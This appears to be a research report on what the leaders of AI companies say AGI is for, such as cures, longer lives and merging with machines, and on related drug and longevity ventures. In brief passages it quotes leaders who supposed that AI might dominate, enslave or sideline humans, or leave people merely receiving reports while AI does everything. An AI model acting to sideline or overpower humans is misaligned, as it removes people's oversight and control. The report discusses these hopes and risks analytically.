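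The transhumanists' network helped DeepMind, one of the first serious AGI companies, raise money. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel had helped start a yearly conference called the Singularity Summit, and DeepMind co-founders Hassabis and Legg both spoke there in August 2010. Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* (2021) that Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. By then Yudkowsky, who wanted to abolish death, had already concluded that a carelessly built AGI would kill everyone.

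DeepMind nearly failed to find funding, according to *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Jasmine Sun retold part of the story on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Venture capitalists would not back scientists who had no product or business plan and refused to commercialise their work. DeepMind was running out of money when Luke Nosek of Founders Fund, which he had started with Thiel and Ken Howery, decided to invest several million dollars in it. Sun said he did so because he believed that AGI was possible and that an invention to end all inventions would be about the coolest thing ever. Thiel and others told him he was crazy even to consider it.

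Of the two men, only Thiel has a record of wanting to defeat death. He pledged $3.5 million to research on ageing in 2006. Torres, a fierce critic of transhumanism, quotes his wish for technology that would let people remake heart, mind and "whole body" in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025). But in Mallaby's account, as Sun gives it, somebody who thought the invention would be magnificent pushed for the deal, and Thiel's firm invested despite Thiel's doubts. If the hope of defeating death had motivated the investment, one would expect Thiel to have pushed for it and the others to have held back.

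Later backers of DeepMind had different reasons for investing. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had become alarmed about AI after reading Yudkowsky, and he invested partly to have a say in how DeepMind handled the danger. Elon Musk also invested, and said in 2014 that he put money into AI companies to keep an eye on them, not for a return. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million and agreed to the founders' request for a board to oversee the ethics of what DeepMind built.

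## What do the leaders of today's AI companies say they are building it for?

### Demis Hassabis

Demis Hassabis still says that DeepMind's plan is to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The plan puzzled investors in 2010, "but we really meant it," he said at Stanford in June 2026 (McDowell, 2026). He had described the same plan to Fortune (2026) in February.

The plan makes sense if a lack of intelligence is what holds back progress on most other problems. Nobody can become an expert in cancer, fusion power and particle physics in one lifetime, but someone who learns to build expert machines can help with all three. Hassabis wants to begin with what he calls "root-node problems". He pictures knowledge as a tree, in which solving a problem near the root opens up whole branches. His best example is the shape of proteins, which largely determines what they do in the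 body. Biologists could spend years working out the shape of a single protein. DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts it from the protein's chemical sequence, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. About four million researchers use AlphaFold, according to 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese write-up of a recent talk.

AlphaFold is better evidence that AI can solve scientific problems than that intelligence has to be solved first. DeepMind built it as a specialised program, without first solving intelligence. Someone could conclude that medicine needs more programs like AlphaFold and can do without AGI. Supporters of Hassabis's view could reply that a team of experts needed years to build a tool for one problem, and that a general system might build hundreds of such tools.

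On the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025, Hassabis said AI might cut the time it takes to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. When the interviewer asked whether that meant the end of disease, he said it was within reach, maybe within the next decade or so, adding, "I don't see why not." In June he told *Wired* that AGI could bring cures, "much healthier and longer lifespans" and new sources of energy, after which people would travel to the stars. Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, found it extraordinary that he expected this to begin in 2030. Hassabis did not say how much longer people would live.

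Demis Hassabis made his newest statement in a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 3 December 2026, soon after he gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chairman. According to 虎嗅网, he said that humanity had reached the foothills of the singularity and that AGI might be only a few years away. He expects AI to have at least ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. But he also said that current systems still fail at some basic problems and cannot come up with a conjecture as original as the Riemann hypothesis. He has gone back to hands-on work at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company he founded, where scarce data and slow clinical trials hold up progress. In January 2025 he hoped to have drugs in trials by the end of that year, but by February 2026 he was hoping for the end of 2026. A year's delay is ordinary in drug development,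 but he had thought disease might end within a decade.

In the *60 Minutes* interview he also said that since childhood he had wanted to understand the biggest questions, such as the nature of consciousness and of reality, and that he built AI as the ultimate tool for advancing knowledge. Curing disease is one use of such a tool, but it may not be what first drew him to AI, and he would presumably have wanted the tool even without that use.

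### Dario Amodei's argument about biology

Most leaders who promise cures do so in a sentence or two. Amodei's argument for them in *Machines of Loving Grace* is detailed enough for a reader to disagree with particular steps.

By "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, Dario Amodei means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His forecasts all start from the day such a system exists, which in 2024 he thought could be as early as 2026, or much later.

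He then asks how much such a country could achieve, and borrows an idea from economics. An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains little from hiring another pilot. In the same way, extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short. Amodei lists five things that might:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace
- data, which no amount of cleverness can replace
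- complexity, because some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict
- human constraints, such as laws and people's habits
- the laws of physics

The first three matter most in biology, and human constraints come in later, with clinical trials. Many biologists therefore expect little from AI. They say it can analyse their data but cannot produce better data. Amodei replies that he is talking about a virtual biologist, not just a tool for analysing data. It would do the whole job, including inventing new ways to measure things and telling people in the laboratory what to do next.

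His crucial claim is that more than half of progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He gives several reasons to think that talent limits the rate of these discoveries. The same few people often make more than one of them. Many could have been made much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Many also began as small projects that nobody thought promising. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many brilliant researchers could pursue them at once. He guesses that powerful AI would make them come at least ten times as fast, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

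He does not predict a hundredfold speed-up, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of getting a hundred years' worth in one year.

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months because the effect was large. If AI produces drugs that plainly work, he thinks each one could realistically take about a year, with many in trials at the same time.

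CRISPR fits this part of Amodei's argument less well. Scientists showed in 2012 that they could programme it to cut chosen DNA. The first treatment based on it worked very well, but regulators didn't approve it until late 2023, eleven years later. Amodei can argue that AI would speed up the steps in between, but AI would then have to help with manufacturing, safety testing and recruiting patients as much as with having ideas.

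He suggests that AI could make reductions in cancer of 95 per cent or more possible. Death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades. A century of progress at that pace, packed into ten years, would cut them by about 87 per cent. Fifty years' worth, the low end of his range, would leave more than a third of deaths. AI would therefore have to beat the trend to reach 95 per cent. Part of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which advances in biology can do little to speed up. He expects some rare and difficult cancers to remain. He hopes Alzheimer's disease can be prevented but warns that existing damage may be very hard to reverse.

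### Living to 150

Amodei applies the same method to lifespan. Life expectancy rose from about 40 years to about 75 in the twentieth century, so he reasons that another, compressed century of progress would double it again to 150. He adds that some drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, and that some turtles live for 200 years.

The case for longer lives is the weakest part of Amodei's essay, and he partly admits it. The earlier gain in life expectancy came mostly from saving children, but the next would have to come from slowing ageing. Between 1900 and 2000, the time a 65-year-old American could expect to live rose only from about 12 more years to about 18. Curing particular diseases would not make up the difference either. The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues calculated in *Science* in 1990 that eliminating every cancer would add only about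 three years to American life expectancy, because people who escape cancer soon die of something else. Amodei answers in a footnote that smooth trends always combine very different causes, and that human science would probably have found a way to continue this one. He may be right, but he gives much less support for this claim than for his claim about discoveries.

Testing the drugs would also be hard, because ageing takes decades and a straightforward trial would too. Amodei thinks the most important need may be a reliable biological marker of ageing, one that researchers can measure quickly and that a drug cannot improve without slowing ageing itself. He notes that even if AI doubled the human lifespan within ten years, people might not know it yet.

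He then says that once people live to 150, medicine may reach the "escape velocity" Kurzweil hopes for, but that there is no guarantee biology allows it.

Amodei is just as ambitious about suffering and human limits, though these parts of the essay have drawn less attention. He thinks AI could help cure most mental illness, and then help with everyday problems such as anxiety or a quick temper. He would like moments of love, beauty and inspiration to make up more of people's lives. His idea of "biological freedom" includes full control over weight, appearance and reproduction. He considers mind uploading almost certainly possible in principle but expects it to take longer than the ten years his essay covers. He presents these goals as an extension of medicine and never calls them transhumanism, though they include most of what transhumanists want.

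### Amodei's father, and what changed after 2024

Amodei's father, Riccardo, died in 2006 after a long illness. The essay does not mention this, but Amodei talked about it to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who profiled him in the newsletter *Big Technology* in July 2025. Within about four years, a medical advance meant that doctors could cure about 95 per cent of cases of the disease, which had previously killed half its patients. Amodei had been studying theoretical physics at Princeton and moved to biology. There he came to think that the problems were too complex for people to solve unaided, and that AI might be able to help.

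He told Kantrowitz this partly to answer people who call him a "doomer" and say that he wants to slow progress down. This made him angry, he said, because his father had died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He therefore had a reason to tell the story, and he told it almost two decades after the event, but his career fits it well. He built probes for recording from neurons and then worked on measuring proteins, years before he had an AI company to defend. He concludes from his father's death that a few years' delay in AI would mean other people lose their parents. A leader who believes this and still argues for caution is, by his own reckoning, accepting some of those deaths.

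In January 2026 Amodei published a second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, about the dangers of AI. thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier writing and actions. The essay was, however, more cautious about human enhancement. Amodei still hoped for much longer lives, but he now worried that attempts to make people more intelligent might also make them unstable or hungry for power. He wrote that uploaded minds might one day help people go beyond their physical limits, but that they carried risks he found disquieting.

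In an August post, Dario Amodei called the statement that AI will cure cancer "more a cliché than it is inspiring" and said that most people think it deceptive (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*). He wrote that "actually curing cancer" would work instead. Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026) quotes a post in which he hoped for "incredible results in the coming years" and some early signs within months.

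Three months later, Amodei repeated the promise to investors. Anthropic began marketing its shares on 10 November with a video in which he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reports the remark and a reply from Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, who called it impossible.

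EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out that the 2024 forecast depended on powerful AI arriving first and set a different goal for each disease. The dates still agree reasonably well. If powerful AI arrives about now, five to ten years after its arrival is also less than a decade or so from November 2026. The predictions for the diseases have changed more. In the essay, Amodei expected "improved treatment" for heart disease, doubted that anyone could easily reverse Alzheimer's, and expected some cancers to persist. He left those reservations out of the sentence he gave investors, although he did say that the age of miracles would come "if we do this right".

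### Sam Altman

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was writing and talking about merging with machines years before he said much about cures. In 2016 he told Tad Friend of the *New Yorker* that without a merger, people and AI would come into conflict and one would enslave the other. He called uploading our brains into the cloud the "full-on-crazy version" of a merger and said, "I'd love that." In 2018 *MIT Technology Review* reported that he had paid a deposit to Nectome, a start-up that proposed to preserve customers' brains for later uploading. He told the magazine he assumed his brain would end up in the cloud.

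Sam Altman's fullest argument for merging with AI is in *The Merge*, a blog post from December 2017. He thought the merger had already started, since phones direct what people do and social media determines how they feel. It could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people should want everyone to be on one team. Otherwise, humans might create digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution.

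In this post, Altman assumed that superhuman AI was coming unless humanity destroyed itself first, so he presented merging as a way to live with AI rather than a reason to build it. His argument also depends on a strong merger. A person with an implant might come to share a machine's aims, but someone who is merely fond of a chatbot can still lose out to it.

His later essays are mostly about abundance. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he predicted that AI would do more and more of the world's work, making labour and goods steadily cheaper. Because the gains would go to the owners of companies and land, he proposed taxing both and paying the proceeds to every American adult, which he estimated could give each of them about $13,500 a year within a decade. He wrote little about disease in that essay. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he imagined that within about ten years some people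 might choose to "plug in" through fast brain–computer interfaces, while many others would live much as they do now, still loving their families and swimming in lakes.

Altman gave more prominence to curing disease in 2025, when OpenAI was raising money for enormous data centres. In January, at the White House launch of one such project, he said that AI would cure diseases at an unprecedented rate. In February he wrote in *Three Observations* that "we can now imagine a world where we cure all diseases". In September he wrote in *Abundant Intelligence* that "maybe" AI could work out how to cure cancer with ten gigawatts of computing power, or could give every student on Earth a personal tutor. Nobody wants to choose between them, he wrote, "so let's go build". He didn't explain how the computing power would lead to a cure, and his claim was much more tentative than Amodei's forecast.

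More recently Altman has talked about control. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) collects six people's views on the singularity, and it quotes Altman, from a September interview, on whose values AI should follow. On merging brains with AI, it gives the views of Kurzweil and the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". Among OpenAI's leaders, Brockman was the one who spoke that autumn of death becoming a choice.

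### Elon Musk

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others, left it, and started the rival company xAI in 2023. He fits the pattern least of the leaders. In a March 2022 interview with *Insider*, he said that people should not try to live for a really long time, because most people never change their minds and society would be stuck with old ideas if they did not die. He said he wanted to stay healthy for longer but was not afraid of dying, and thought death might come as a relief.

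At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he called ageing a very solvable problem and predicted its cause would turn out to be obvious. He reasoned that all parts of the body age at about the same rate, and said he had never seen anyone with an old left arm and a young right one. But he also said he had not put much time into the question, and he repeated the worry that society would ossify. His observation about arms is suggestive at best, since many separate processes could run at a common rate if they all depend on the same bloodstream.

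Musk says he is building AI to gain knowledge. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who argues against building AGI, quotes Musk's aim for xAI as "just trying to understand the universe". Musk has also argued that this aim would make AI safer, because a truly curious AI would find people interesting and keep them around. When his rocket company SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, he wrote of making a "sentient sun" and extending the light of consciousness to the stars.

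Musk pursues human enhancement through Neuralink, his brain-implant company. Its first patients were paralysed people, who use the implant to control computers. In 2019 Musk described a further aim. He said that even benign AI would leave people behind, but that a fast enough connection to the brain would give them the option of merging with AI. This reasoning is close to Altman's and even closer to Moravec's. Musk has also called humanity a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence, which makes it less clear how much he expects people to matter once superintelligence exists.

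### Ilya Sutskever

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, when he left to co-found Safe Superintelligence, which he now runs. In Tonje Hessen Schei's documentary *iHuman* (2019), he says that AI will solve unemployment, disease and poverty, but will also create new problems. He also says that the future will be good for the AIs regardless, and that it would be nice if it were good for humans as well.

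Sutskever has given different reasons for his own interest in AI. In a 2023 TED talk he described how, at five or six, he found it strange and almost disturbing that he was conscious at all. He later thought that an intelligent computer might reveal something about human consciousness. He was also simply curious about how intelligence works. Hinton, who taught him, gives much the same reason for his own career.

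Sutskever has moved from interest in merging with AI towards reluctance. In October 2023 he told *MIT Technology Review* that many people might one day choose to become part AI, with the most daring going first. Asked whether he would do it himself, he said "maybe". In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that he would like the first superintelligences to care about all sentient life, which he thought might be easier to achieve than care for humans alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. But he saw a long-run problem if an AI does everything for a person and merely sends reports, because the person no longer takes part. He offered a solution that he said he did not like, in which people become part AI through an advanced version of Neuralink, so that they understand whatever the AI understands.

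### Company missions

The companies' official missions are much vaguer than what their leaders say. OpenAI's original mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Google DeepMind's is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Safe Superintelligence's founders announced that its name was also its mission. Aguirre quotes declarations from eight companies (three of them Chinese) or their leaders, and none mentions disease, ageing or suffering. He was looking for evidence that the companies intend to build AGI, so he had no reason to include their hopes for it. Still, the wording is compatible with any of the aims described in this report, or with none of them.

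Anthropic's papers for investors describe its aims in both general and specific terms. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, gives the company's legal purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors have to balance that purpose against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of others the company affects. The founders' letter, which came with the filing, says that AI could cure cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. It does not list doubling the human lifespan, which Amodei discussed at length in his own essay. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, was struck by how far the letter's ambitions go beyond helping scientists to write code and summarise papers.

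A vague purpose constrains a company less than a specific one. If Anthropic's charter promised to cure cancer, its directors would have to weigh every decision against that promise, and everybody could see whether they had kept it. Isomorphic Labs, which does state an ambition to "solve all disease", only designs drugs. Mark Zuckerberg pursues general intelligence and the end of disease through separate organisations. Meta, which he runs, aims to build general intelligence and make it widely available, while the charity he founded with his wife, Priscilla Chan, set out in 2016 to help cure, prevent or manage all disease by the end of the century.

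### Who promises what

| | Cures | Much longer lives | Changing human nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | The end of disease, perhaps within about a decade | "Longer lifespans", without a figure | Not a theme of his forecasts |
| Amodei | Most diseases, with an argument and dates | 150 years, possibly with no fixed limit | Control over body and mood; uploading later, with misgivings |
| Altman | All diseases, in general terms | Expected to have his own brain uploaded | Merging, to avoid conflict with AI |
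| Musk | Mainly implants for disabled people | Thinks it feasible and argues against it | Merging, to avoid being left behind |
| Sutskever | Said in 2019 that AI would solve disease | Not a theme | Becoming part AI, a solution he dislikes |

Cures for disease are the most widely shared promise. Of the five, only Amodei has given a figure for how much longer people might live. Altman, Musk and Sutskever have talked about joining people to machines, but chiefly as a way to cope with an AI that would otherwise defeat, outpace or sideline humans. The same reasoning could lead someone to conclude that it would be simpler not to build the AI.

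Some leaders make none of these promises when they explain their work. Aguirre quotes Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese company DeepSeek, as saying that its goal is to "explore the essence of AGI". In a 2023 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang said that curiosity was the main reason for the research and that he wanted to test, among other things, whether human intelligence is fundamentally a matter of language.

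## Have these aims changed what AI companies and researchers work on?

If hopes of ending disease or ageing guide AI companies, they should affect which problems the companies choose, what they fund and whom they hire. But a company that expects general intelligence to do the work of biologists could spend years on research with no visible link to medicine. DeepMind first became known for programs that played Atari games and Go. OpenAI, founded in December 2015, spent much of its early effort on the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand. Both companies treated such tasks as practice for general learning methods. This work fits Hassabis's plan to solve intelligence first, but it would also suit people who simply wanted to know how intelligence works.

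### One tool for every science, or one for each job

To develop a drug, researchers read what others have found, choose a target (usually a protein whose behaviour they want to change), design a molecule and test it on cells and animals. Then they plan trials, recruit patients, analyse the results and write thousands of pages for regulators. OpenAI estimates that this process takes 10 to 15 years in the United States from the discovery of a target, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Regulators approve only one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials.

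A tool for one of these jobs can save no more than the time that job takes. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a job takes a fraction p of the total time and a tool makes it s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose chemists spend three years of a twelve-year project designing the molecule, so p is a quarter. A tool that did their work instantly would cut the project to nine years, making it only a third faster. A general system that doubled the speed of every job would cut it to six, and its owners could then use the system on batteries or fusion.

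That is a good argument for breadth, but even a general system has to wait while patients take a drug and doctors observe the effects. Speed also doesn't reduce the share of drugs that fail, which is nine in ten. If researchers chose better candidates and two in ten succeeded, they would need half as many trials for each approved drug. A narrow program might help them choose as well as a general one would.

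The case for narrow AI starts from exactly defined tasks. Researchers can measure how often a program built for one task goes wrong, and they don't have to worry about what else it might do. Aguirre relies on this argument when he calls for companies to build powerful tools but avoid systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He thinks the tools could deliver most of what people want from AGI, including cures.

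Insilico Medicine, which isn't trying to build AGI, has developed one of the most advanced drugs designed with AI. It used one set of programs to pick a protein involved in lung scarring and another to design a molecule that blocks it. In a trial of 71 patients in China, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in twelve weeks, while those on placebo lost about 20. The groups were small, and larger trials often fail to repeat results like these. Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, also wants to slow ageing, so a person can hope for much longer lives without trying to build general AI.

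Narrow programs usually need a lot of data, though. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over about fifty years and placed in a public database. Few questions in biology have a comparable dataset. Nobody has forty years of data on people taking a drug against ageing, for example. To answer such a question, someone has to decide what to measure and how, and Amodei would give that part of the job to a virtual biologist. The disagreement is therefore largely about what holds medicine back. Narrow programs may be enough if the obstacles are mostly prediction problems with plenty of data, but pursuing general intelligence looks better if researchers mostly lack the right data or don't yet know what to ask.

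In practice the two routes overlap. AlphaFold 2 uses attention, a technique that became central to AI through Google's work on machine translation. Research on general methods can produce better narrow tools long before anyone builds AGI, and even if nobody ever does.

### DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs

Hassabis heard about protein folding from a fellow student at Cambridge in the 1990s, and DeepMind took it up in 2016, soon after its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaFold 2, the version that largely solved the problem for single proteins, begins by looking up related proteins in other species. If two positions in the amino acid chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network uses many such clues to estimate the amino acids' relative positions, revises the estimate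 several times and converts it into three-dimensional coordinates.

DeepMind probably brought accurate prediction of protein shapes forward by a few years. Other scientists would have kept working on the problem without it. Every two years they test their programs in a contest called CASP, on proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published. After the 2018 contest, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi estimated on his blog that the first AlphaFold had made about two contests' worth of progress in one. AlphaFold 2 did far better again in 2020. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington built a somewhat less accurate program within months, but only after seeing DeepMind outline its approach.

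DeepMind could have chosen protein folding without any medical hopes. The problem was famous, the data were public and the contest supplied a score, all of which appealed to researchers who had been working on games. Meta's researchers built a similar program, ESMFold, and released predicted structures for more than 600 million proteins. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Meta had broken up the team as it turned to AI that could make money. DeepMind expanded its work on proteins in the same period. One would expect this difference if Hassabis's interest in biology mattered, but two companies are too few to isolate a cause.

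AlphaFold also helped DeepMind recruit. According to the Nobel committee's account of the 2024 chemistry prize, John Jumper, who had just finished a doctorate in theoretical chemistry, applied to DeepMind after hearing rumours that it had begun to predict protein structures. He later led the work and shared the prize.

Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs inside Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2021 to turn these programs into medicines. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) explains that AlphaFold 3, from 2024, added predictions of how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, so a chemist can see where a possible drug might attach. Isomorphic's own system, IsoDDE, estimates how tightly the drug will bind. A drug that binds weakly may do nothing at a safe dose, so chemists use the estimate to decide which molecules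 are worth making. In February 2026 the company announced that IsoDDE had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of predicting how proteins fit together with other molecules.

These models are all narrow, in that they predict only how molecules behave. Isomorphic Labs (2026) now combines them with agents that "navigate and reason over highly complex biological systems". General reasoning is therefore now part of the work, but specialised models still make the physical predictions.

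Isomorphic raised $600 million from investors in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026. When it announced the last round on 17 November, its results were still preclinical and it had not yet given a drug to a patient.

Profit alone would be reason enough for most of this work, even for a company with no interest in ending all disease. Lilly and Novartis together paid Isomorphic $82.5 million up front in January 2024 for help designing drugs, and venture capitalists expect a return. MSD, another large drug company, also partnered with Isomorphic in November 2026. Robinson's *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that MSD is contributing its own data to a search for cancer drugs. AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026) adds that MSD will develop and sell any resulting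 drug, while Isomorphic receives an upfront payment and possible later ones.

Cases where helping medicine conflicts with making money are more revealing. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code in 2021 and gave away predictions for about 200 million proteins in 2022. When it announced AlphaFold 3 two years later, it withheld the code and limited what outsiders could do on its website. Scientists protested, and six months later it released the code for academic use. Isomorphic keeps IsoDDE private. As the programs became more useful for designing drugs, the companies shared less. Keeping a design program secret makes it less useful to other laboratories looking for cures. The companies can answer that no one will pay for a clinical trial without exclusive rights to the drug, which is largely true under present patent law, but those rights don't require a secret design program.

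Hassabis's choices are better evidence of what he wants. He started a drug company while running one of the leading AGI laboratories. He has since stopped running the laboratory day to day and returned to hands-on work on drugs, which someone who cared only about reaching AGI first would be unlikely to do.

### OpenAI and Retro Biosciences

Altman paid for research on ageing before OpenAI did any. In 2018 Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, announced a programme for biology companies that would focus first on healthy lifespan and diseases of old age. Retro Biosciences, which started in 2021, aims to add ten healthy years to human life. In 2022 it announced $180 million in funding without naming the source. MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2023) reported that Altman had provided all of it, one of the largest investments by an individual in a longevity start-up. He told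 the magazine that he had put nearly all his readily available wealth into Retro and the fusion-power company Helion, which received $375 million from him.

Altman's investment suggests that his interest in longer lives is serious. He may also expect to make money, since a drug that slowed ageing would be enormously valuable, but cautious investors avoid fields in which regulators have never approved a product. If he had been certain that AGI would soon solve ageing, he would have had little reason to spend $180 million on laboratory biology first. He may have been unsure when AGI would come, or thought that it would need a laboratory ready to test its ideas.

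Technology billionaires who are not building AGI have made similar investments. Amy Dockser Marcus reported that Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, co-founded NewLimit, which has raised more than $200 million to rejuvenate cells. She also wrote that Jeff Bezos reportedly helped to fund Altos Labs, which has raised $3 billion. In 2013, several months before it bought DeepMind, Google founded Calico to study ageing. Rich people in technology were evidently willing to fund longevity research whether or not they expected AI to solve ageing. The field would exist without the AGI company founder who has added a good deal of money to it.

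OpenAI's own work with Retro began with the Yamanaka factors, four proteins that can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell, which can then become any kind of tissue. Biologists hope a milder dose could make old cells behave like young ones without changing what kind of cell they are. With the natural proteins, fewer than one cell in a thousand usually becomes a stem cell, and the process can take three weeks.

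OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Retro tried to improve the four Yamanaka factors. OpenAI made a model called GPT-4b micro by taking a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, a general model behind ChatGPT, and training it further, mostly on protein sequences but also on text about what the proteins do and which other proteins they interact with. Retro's scientists used it to suggest new versions of two of the factors, SOX2 and KLF4, and tested the suggestions on human skin and connective-tissue cells.

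More than 30 per cent of the suggested versions of SOX2 beat the natural protein at switching on stem-cell markers, although they differed from it on average in more than 100 of its 317 amino acids. Searches of this kind usually change only a few amino acids at a time, and typically fewer than one in ten candidates succeeds. Nearly half the suggested versions of KLF4 beat the best mixtures from the SOX2 round. When the scientists combined the best versions of both proteins, the cells showed more than fifty times as much of the stem-cell markers as cells treated with the natural factors.

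The fiftyfold figure makes the gain sound larger than it is, because the natural factors produce so little. On the tenth day, the scientists detected neither of two late markers in cells treated with those factors, and dividing by a number near zero gives a huge ratio. A second result is easier to interpret. When the scientists used a different delivery method on cells from three donors over 50, more than 30 per cent of the cells began to show stem-cell markers within seven days.

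Even so, most of these tests measured how well the proteins make stem cells, which is only part of what a treatment for ageing would need. A skin cell that turns fully into a stem cell is no longer skin, and inside a body it can form a tumour. The evidence on rejuvenation comes from one experiment, in which the scientists damaged the cells' DNA with a drug and then looked for broken strands. Cells with the new proteins had fewer breaks than cells with the natural ones, but the difference was only modestly statistically significant (p = 0.04 for one of the new mixtures). The experiment does not show that the proteins would make a person live longer.

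OpenAI credits a "domain-specific model" for the result. It started from a general model but had to train it heavily on proteins before Retro could use it in this way, so the result does not clearly support either side of the argument about general AI. OpenAI made a similar choice in April 2026, when it started a series of life sciences models with GPT-Rosalind, which it designed to reason better about biochemistry and genomics.

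Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had invested $180 million in Retro, which makes OpenAI's motive for the collaboration harder to judge. OpenAI disclosed the investment and said that its research team had formed the collaboration. The team may well have chosen Retro on its merits, since Retro had the cells, the equipment and a problem that suited the model. But OpenAI also gained a striking demonstration for customers in the drug industry, and Retro gained better proteins and a good deal of publicity.

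Retro's first drug to reach patients, RTR242, came from other work in its laboratory. The pill is meant to help cells break down and recycle their waste, which they do less well with age. According to Longevity.Technology's *Retro Bio commences first-in-human trial*, the first participant received it in 2025, and it is a small molecule. GPT-4b micro designs proteins, so it cannot have designed this drug. *Retro Biosciences*, a profile on lifespan.io, describes a Phase I trial in Australia, the stage that mainly tests safety, and gives inherited early-onset Alzheimer's disease as the drug's first target. In May 2026 Retro's chief executive, Joe Betts-LaCroix, said the trial had found no side effects serious enough to limit the dose, according to STAT's *Longevity startup Retro Biosciences says latest fundraising values it at $1.8 billion*.

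Retro is still small, with 96 employees according to Contrary Research's *Retro Biosciences*. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was raising $1 billion, partly from Altman, to pay for trials of three drugs. Retro Biosciences' *Next Phase* (2026) announced the first part of its next funding round in May 2026, at a valuation of $1.8 billion before the new money. It lists protein engineering with AI alongside cell therapy and other programmes, and ends by inviting people interested in a longer healthy life to apply for jobs.

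Another company, the Boston start-up Life Biosciences, has already begun testing cell reprogramming in people. *First Human Receives Experimental Therapy to Reverse Cellular Aging* (Phelan, 2026) reports that the company treated its first patient in June 2026. Doctors inject a modified virus into the eye of a patient with glaucoma. The virus carries genes for three of the four Yamanaka factors, which the company hopes will restore ageing nerve cells. Biologists developed this treatment over many years without a model like OpenAI's. Retro's proteins may eventually work better, but so far the general-AI companies have been slower to get cell reprogramming to patients than a company that started from the biology.

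In January 2026, OpenAI also invested in Merge Labs, a start-up Altman co-founded to connect brains to computers, which raised about $250 million in its first round. The investment closely matches a hope Altman had written about almost a decade earlier, that people would merge with machines.

### Anthropic's drug programmes

Anthropic has begun to do drug research itself as well as selling software to drug researchers. Its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) names six partners that its scientists had worked closely with for several months, from the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb to small firms such as BigHat Biosciences and Enveda. The company has also started its own programmes, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, a group of muscle-wasting diseases. A month earlier, Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps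 AI Drug Program* (2026) reported that Anthropic had its own laboratory and had gone beyond tests on computers.

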